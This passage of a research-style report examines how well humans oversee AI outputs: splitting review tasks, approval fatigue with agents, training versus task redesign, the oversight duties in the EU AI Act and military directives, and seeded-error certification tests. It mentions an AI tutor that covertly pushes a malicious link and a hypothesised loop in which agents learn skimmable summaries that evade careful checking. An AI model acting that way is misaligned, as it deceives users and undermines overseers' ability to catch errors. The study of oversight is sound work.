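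Splitting the task didn't detectably help, whether the AI was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues think it carries less risk of over-reliance, because it didn't help much more when the AI was right than when it was wrong. People had no control over the final answer, which GPT-5-mini assembled.

Results varied with the type of question. Splitting seemed to help with questions that required several separate facts, which people could look up one at a time. It also raised accuracy on long stories from 37.5% to 62.5%, but GPT-5-mini had passed almost none of those parts to people, so this improvement is weak evidence about human review.

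The final answer was wrong on all 17 questions about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten questions about gardening, such as how to remove weeds, and none about whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious. Training the reviewers to recognise deception would not have helped much, because nobody asked them to look for it. Better instructions for dividing the task might have helped.

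The participants were not experts, and some questions needed expert knowledge. Splitting may work better for a radiologist or an accountant who can answer the difficult parts. The samples were also small, with 4 to 46 questions of each type.

### Approving an agent's every step

Users of AI agents already review work in small parts. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or sending messages, and may ask the user for permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this kind of oversight "degrades the overseer". Repeated requests cause approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Over time, people who leave their work to an agent also lose the skills they need to judge that work.

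On attention, they argue that the user wants to finish a task but must also check an agent that produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. Because most requests are routine, the user settles into quick, habitual approval and finds it hard to switch to careful thought when a dangerous request arrives. The user's skills also fade with fewer chances to weigh evidence or solve problems, much as Bainbridge described in plant operators.

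Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as success when they train an agent, tired users will reward it for confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agent's output then becomes harder to check, which leads to more careless approvals.

Each step is plausible, but this is a position paper with no measurements of its own. For approval fatigue, it cites an engineering post by Anthropic, a working paper, an online encyclopedia with an unnamed author and a study of boredom among people supervising unmanned vehicles. Its evidence for skill loss includes an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which is relevant but can't rule out other causes. It also cites early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show whether those people would miss more AI errors.

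Users' accounts give the argument some support. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who used AI agents said their attention drifted while the agent worked, and they didn't notice some lapses at the time. But they also adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Checking low-stakes work less closely can be sensible. These self-reports can't show how many errors people missed, or whether they missed more as the session went on.

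Users' approval rates would not answer the question either, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of an agent's requests if few were harmful. The closest measurements come from hospitals, where there is mixed evidence on whether fewer alerts improve clinicians' responses.

A direct test would randomly assign users to approve either every step or only the consequential ones, and plant the same errors early and late in the session. If those approving every step missed more of the late errors, that would be good evidence of approval fatigue. A test for skill loss would take months and have to compare how well people who did and did not use the agent could still do the work unaided.

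Mitchell and colleagues also recommend seeded errors, which they call canaries, to detect when a reviewer needs a break or retraining. They also propose fewer and better-chosen approval requests, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. Such practice is a form of training, so even if they are right about skill loss, it would not be purely a job design problem. Approval fatigue is closer to being one, because well-trained people can get tired too.

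### Training and other changes compared

The table compares the effects of changing the task with those of training reviewers, using results from across the evidence. A failure is a wrong decision or answer in a case where the AI was wrong, unless the table gives another measure.

| Change | Failures before and after | Preventable share | Effect when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changes to the task** | | | |
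| Show evidence without the AI's reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | 55% → 36% | 35% | Accuracy fell from 86% to 79% |
| Make people think first, wait or ask for advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | 64% → 48% followed the AI | 25% | Accuracy fell by about 5 points |
| Attribute a harsh mark to a colleague instead of an AI (Goulas and colleagues) | 1.58 → 1.38 points from the fair mark | 13% | Not tested |
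| Show two AI answers (Xu and colleagues) | 81% → 75% | 7% | Accuracy rose from 44% to 61% |
| Require a corrected figure (Beck and colleagues) | 34% → 32% of all decisions | 6% | Fewer wrong overrides, but more missed errors |
| Split the task (Xu and colleagues) | 81% → 80% | 1% | No significant change |
| **Training** | | | |
| Practice with one early AI failure (Reichenbach and colleagues) | 20% → 5% | 78% | Not measured |
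| Practice with missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | 80% → 18% on the first missed alarm | 77% | Not measured |
| Order to check and lesson on automation bias (Skitka) | 64% → 43% | 33% | Not reported |
| General warning about AI error (Vicente and Matute) | 32% → 24% | 26% | No detectable change |
| Lessons on one model's weak spots (Mozannar and colleagues) | 23% → 17% of all answers | 24% | Not reported separately |
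| Two-hour workshop (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*) | 67% → 52% | 23% | Slightly more wrong overrides |
| AI literacy text (Puppart and Aru) | 56% → 49% | 13% | Wrong overrides nearly doubled |

It would be unsafe to use this table to rank brief instruction, practice with AI failures and changes to the task. Practice appears to prevent a far larger share of failures than the other two, which appear similar, but the two largest shares rest on a few failures among students who had accurate instruments to check and took the test soon after practising.

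Different initial failure rates also distort the comparison. Practice with an early failure prevented 78% of failures, or about 16 for every 100 AI errors. Hiding the AI's reasoning and verdict prevented only 35%, but that was about 19 for every 100 AI errors, because people failed more often to begin with.

The figures from Xu and colleagues are especially hard to compare with the rest because their baseline is people who had no AI help. They measure whether help made people better at hard questions, whereas most other rows measure whether people resisted an AI error that everyone was shown. The shares for splitting the task, showing two answers and reading the literacy text could all be zero. The teachers' result measures distance from a fair mark, so a 13% reduction doesn't mean that 13% fewer teachers made a mistake.

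Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable, because the people and the task are the same. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, the warning prevented 9% of errors on the kind of image that the AI got wrong, while removing the AI prevented 89%. But removing the AI is a poor remedy when it is more accurate than its users. The workers choosing ingredients did much better without AI on the questions it got wrong, but their accuracy across all questions was 42% without it and about 57% with it.

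## Training duties and certification for AI reviewers

Lawmakers and armed forces already require some organisations to train the people who oversee AI, but their requirements differ. An employer can meet an attendance requirement by sending staff on a course, but to meet a competence requirement it must choose people who can do the job. A test requirement is stricter still, because someone has to measure whether they can.

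### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. Article 4 originally required both to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* weakened this duty in July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stated reasons were that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

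A company could probably comply by offering a short course or some reading material, without testing anyone. This may weaken oversight only slightly, since the evidence that brief literacy teaching helps is mixed. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's limitations made slightly more mistakes in total than those who read a general introduction.

Articles 14 and 26 deal with oversight more directly, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. Article 14 requires providers to supply a system that enables reviewers to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a low standard, because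 students in Skitka's flight simulator who had just had a lesson on automation bias still followed 43% of the wrong directives.

Article 26 is more demanding, because it requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. This fits the evidence better than a training requirement alone, since a reviewer without authority cannot act on what they notice. But the Act does not define competence for any particular job or prescribe a test of it. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how to meet the requirement or enforce it.

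Deployers will at least have material for training, because Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state a system's accuracy and any known circumstances that may affect it. An instructor could use this information to teach reviewers when the system is more likely to be wrong. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and could use them to compare reviewers if they knew which outputs were wrong.

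The strictest rule covers software that identifies people remotely, for example by face recognition. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each accepts 40% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 16%. The benefit shrinks if the same lookalikes fool both people. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, border control, migration and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so the rule may not apply to cases like the wrongful arrest in Detroit.

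Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Even then, a model already on the market can stay in use without new obligations unless its design changes significantly. The Commission can limit Article 14, but not Article 26, for products whose own safety laws give equal protection.

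### Weapons and targeting software

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The main American policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the armed services to establish training, doctrine and procedures for these weapons, and to design controls that trained operators can readily understand.

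The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says operators and commanders must also use this training to understand a weapon's capabilities and limits "in realistic operational conditions". This competence requirement addresses the criticism of the Patriot crews' rote drills. The directive also calls for certification processes, but it describes them only for the staff who test and evaluate the weapons.

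Training matters especially for weapons that can operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, a group identified in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it is unclear how far it covers Maven, which proposes targets but does not fire at them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system, and that this requires a new definition. If Maven falls outside the current definition, the directive's training requirements do not apply to its use. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. The update was still pending on 24 July, and the training provisions may have changed since.

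The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, is broader but weaker. In the passage Kahn and colleagues quote, states "should" train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits well enough to make judgements in context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Including people who approve its use is sensible, because commanders' choices may have mattered more than operators' skill in the case of Lavender. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it lets each state decide what counts as sufficient understanding.

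### Content moderators

The EU's Digital Services Act mostly obliges large platforms to disclose how they moderate content. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, makes more specific recommendations in its codes of practice on illegal content under the Online Safety Act. Large services, and smaller ones with several kinds of risk, should give moderators training and materials that enable them to identify and remove illegal content. If a service finds that its moderators do not understand a particular kind of harm, it should teach them about it. Services need only give volunteer moderators the materials.

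The codes also recommend accuracy targets for moderation decisions. A service could measure accuracy with seeded errors, which are known errors placed among ordinary cases. It could also count how often an auditor agrees with its moderators, but this is less informative.

| Rule | Attendance | Competence | Test of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Employers must support AI literacy by some means | No guaranteed level | None |
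| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Not required | The system must make competent oversight possible | None |
| AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027) | Reviewers must have the necessary training | Required but not defined | None prescribed |
| Directive 3000.09 | Training must exist, and operators and commanders must use it | They must understand the weapon's limits | The provisions described here require tests of the weapon |
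| Political Declaration | States should train users and those who approve use | "Sufficiently understand" the system | None in the training provision |
| Ofcom's codes | Moderators should receive training and materials | These should enable moderators to identify illegal content | Accuracy targets for the service |

### What some certificates examine

An employer that has to show that its reviewers are competent may look for a certificate. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers one called Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, with a multiple-choice exam on AI law, risk and governance. ISACA, an association best known for certifying computer auditors, has a similar exam for people who audit AI. These are reasonable qualifications for writing a company's AI policy or inspecting its records. A multiple-choice exam can show whether candidates know what automation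 bias is, but it can't measure how often they would approve a scan on which the software had missed a bleed.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, applies to organisations rather than individuals. To obtain a certificate, an organisation must work out what competence its staff need, make sure they have it and keep evidence. This evidence can be records of education, training or experience, so a company could obtain the certificate without knowing how many AI errors its reviewers catch.

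These exams and records are probably weak evidence of how well a reviewer can detect a particular system's errors. In the comparison of West Point cadets and civilians, people's AI background, measured partly by a two-question quiz, did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. A professional exam is much more thorough but tests the same kind of knowledge. The certifying bodies could check whether certified people detect more errors by having them and uncertified people review the same AI outputs, some of them wrong.

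### Licences and exams in older professions

Nuclear power and aviation come closer to testing oversight. American reactor operators must pass a written exam and an operating test to get a licence. Much of the operating test takes place in a simulator, where examiners stage faults and watch how the operator responds. Operators must requalify regularly, and airline pilots also take repeated proficiency checks. Unlike a course certificate, these tests measure what people do when a machine goes wrong.

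The effect of licensing on safety is harder to establish, because nobody may run a reactor or fly an airliner without a licence, so there is no unlicensed group to compare. The Lahore trial similarly had no untrained group. Engineering, procedures and other crew members also contribute a lot to good safety records.

American rules for mammography rely more on experience. A doctor who interprets mammograms has to read at least 960 over two years to stay qualified, but does not have to reach a minimum detection rate. Diana Buist and colleagues reported in *Radiology* in 2011 that doctors who read more mammograms each year had fewer false alarms but found about the same proportion of cancers. A minimum number of cases might reduce unnecessary follow-up tests without reducing missed cancers. Even the lower rate of false alarms may not come from practice, because better readers might choose to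 read more.

Britain's breast screening programme has a scheme called PERFORMS, in which readers interpret sets of difficult mammograms with known outcomes and compare their results with their colleagues'. This is much closer to a test of error detection. A version for AI reviewers would need to show the software's answer alongside each scan, because someone who reads well alone may still accept wrong advice.

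There is more evidence on outcomes for physicians' board certification. Sharp and colleagues reviewed it in 2002 and found that about half of the results favoured certified doctors, while most of the rest showed no difference. Doctors who pass a difficult exam were probably already more able or better trained, so even the favourable results do not show that preparing for the exam improved their work.

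A change in American certification rules removed much of this selection problem. Internists certified before 1990 could keep their certificates for life, while those certified later had to renew every ten years. In *JAMA* in 2014, Bradley Gray and colleagues compared doctors certified in 1989 with those certified in 1991. The two groups had passed similar exams two years apart, so selection should have affected them about equally. The renewal requirement made no detectable difference to hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented, although costs grew slightly less for patients of the doctors who had to renew. In the same issue, Hayes and colleagues found no difference in the quality of primary care between internists with lifetime and time-limited certificates at four veterans' hospitals.

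These results are evidence against the idea that periodic exams make professionals better. They are weaker evidence about the first exam, because both groups had passed it. The exams also tested broad medical knowledge, whereas a test for AI reviewers could measure the exact task they do.

Research on face comparison suggests that a certificate of attendance is weak evidence of skill. Towler and colleagues (2019) evaluated professional courses in comparing faces and found little or no improvement in accuracy, although nearly all the trainees in one evaluation believed they had improved. A proficiency test would be more useful to an employer. For instance, it would have identified the most accurate Australian passport officers far better than their length of service did.

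### A test with 30 seeded errors

A valid test for AI reviewers could be quite simple. The examiner gives a reviewer outputs from the system they will oversee, including 30 known errors, and the reviewer passes by catching at least 25. If the reviewer catches each error with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of passing is:

P(pass) = sum from k = 25 to 30 of C(30, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(30 − k)

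Here C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 30 errors the reviewer catches. The table gives the results for this test and for a shorter one with 10 errors and a pass mark of 8.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Chance of passing with 25 of 30 | Chance of passing with 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 93% |
| 80% | 43% | 68% |
| 70% | 8% | 38% |

Both tests pass nearly all the strong reviewers, but the shorter one also passes more than a third of those who catch only 70% of errors. Even with 30 errors, one person's score is uncertain. Someone who catches 25 scores 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 94%. Resits also make the 30-error test easier to pass. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors has an 8% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 21% chance of passing at least once in three.

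The choice of errors matters as much as their number. The workers who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of errors that broke the accounting rules. With 30 misspelt figures, a typical worker would pass about half the time. If 15 of the 30 errors broke the rules instead, that worker would almost never pass. Examiners should therefore use mistakes the system has made, in roughly the proportions it makes them. They should also set a separate minimum for any kind of error that could kill someone, so that a reviewer can't pass by being good at catching harmless ones.

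The test also needs correct outputs, to count how often the reviewer wrongly rejects one. For example, it could include 100 and allow the reviewer to reject at most ten.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Chance of passing both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good judgement | 90% | 5% | 92% |
| Same detection, but too suspicious | 90% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Too trusting | 70% | 5% | 8% |

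The limit of ten is arbitrary. A hospital might allow more wrong overrides because a missed bleed does far more harm than a second look, while a platform that removes millions of posts might allow fewer.

In this test, 23% of the outputs are wrong, far more than reviewers of a good system would normally see. People also look harder when they know they are being tested. A better test would plant errors in ordinary work without announcing when they will appear, as airports do with fictional threats in X-ray images. A reviewer who handles 200 cases a day, including two with planted errors, would see 30 planted errors in 15 working days. The employer could check a random sample of the other cases to count wrong overrides.

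Secret tests also measure what reviewers do when nobody seems to be watching. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors OpenAI paid to grade its model's answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. These contractors might well have passed a supervised exam.

### Better reviewers or better-chosen ones

A test like this could make certification look very effective even if it taught nobody anything. Suppose 100 people apply to be reviewers. Half of them catch 90% of errors and the other half catch 70%, so the whole group misses 20% on average. About 46 of the stronger candidates and four of the weaker ones pass. Those who pass miss 11.5% of errors on average, 42% less than the whole group.

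An employer that can reject the people who fail does get this gain, but it is not part of the preventable share. The gain disappears if the employer needs all 100 people, because those who fail would miss about 28.5% of the errors they review. A profession short of staff, such as military targeting as Shanahan describes it, may not be able to reject many candidates.

Researchers could test whether certification improves reviewers by randomly choosing who must prepare for and take the test, then planting errors in everyone's work some months later. Comparing everyone chosen for certification, including those who failed, with everyone not chosen would remove the effect of selection. Some of the benefit might come from feedback during the test itself, because finding planted errors is also practice.

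Failing the test would be most useful if an instructor then taught the reviewer the missing skill instead of repeating a general course. The results could show, for example, that the reviewer catches mistyped figures but misses breaches of the accounting rules, or rejects too many correct outputs.

### When the model changes

A pass applies to the system the reviewer was tested on. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of an AI system's errors, and then an update changes the system so that half of its errors are of a new kind. If the reviewer catches only half of the new ones, their overall detection rate falls to 70%. They would still have a 93% chance of passing a test based on the old version, but about a 6% chance of passing one based on the new version.

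Retesting every reviewer after every minor update would be expensive and probably unnecessary. If the new version makes the same kinds of mistakes at similar rates on known cases, the old certificate is still good evidence. If it makes new kinds, reviewers could practise on examples and take a shorter test that concentrates on those mistakes.

Directive 3000.09 already requires the military services to test changes they make to a weapon after its initial operational testing, and to monitor whether changes in its design or surroundings call for more tests. When they do, they could also decide whether operators need a new test. Under the AI Act, an older system can lose its exemption if its design changes significantly. That would be a good time for deployers to check their reviewers too.

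### Competence without time or authority

The case for certification is strongest where reviewers differ a lot in skill and nobody can tell who is good. Without a test, an employer might treat a certificate of attendance as proof of the competence that Article 26 requires, and discover that a reviewer cannot do the job only after a patient is injured. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommended qualification standards for similar reasons. A test can also reassure good reviewers, who may otherwise never learn whether they are catching errors.

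The main objection to certification is that it shifts blame to people who lack the time or authority to do what the certificate implies they can. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility "but not the agency" to prevent harm. A certificate could strengthen that illusion. After an accident, an employer could point out that the reviewer was certified and blame carelessness rather than the pace of work.

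The invented example of hurried reviewers shows how unfair this could be. A trained reviewer who misses 8 of 50 errors when unhurried and 28 when hurried would pass the 30-error test about 65% of the time in an unhurried exam, but practically never at the hurried pace of their normal work. An exam of the reviewer would also not reveal whether their organisation penalises people who override the system, which McClune says some do even though the law requires those people to have that power.

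In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) objects to certifying individuals at all. On this view, effective oversight depends on professionals' relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect, and is not a skill they can develop and carry from one workplace to another. A radiologist who can ask a colleague about a doubtful scan, for example, may catch errors that neither would catch alone. Banks also worries that confident AI outputs discourage people from asking each other for advice.

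That is a good reason to let candidates consult colleagues during a test if they can do so at work. It does not show that individual skill is unimportant, since the passport officers' scores varied widely on the same task under the same conditions.

The objection about blame is strongest against an exam that employers hold away from the job. If the seeded errors appear at the normal pace, on the normal screen and with the usual consequences for overriding the AI, the test measures the working conditions as well as the person. A reviewer who fails when most colleagues pass probably needs more training or a different job. But if nearly everyone fails, including people who do well with more time, the employer has to slow the work down or hire more reviewers.

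Regulators could build this into a certificate that lists the system, its version, the longest queue the reviewer can handle safely and the reviewer's power to stop an action. An employer that exceeded the queue limit would be using an uncertified reviewer. This would cost more than sending staff on a course, so it makes most sense where a missed error could kill someone or send an innocent person to prison.
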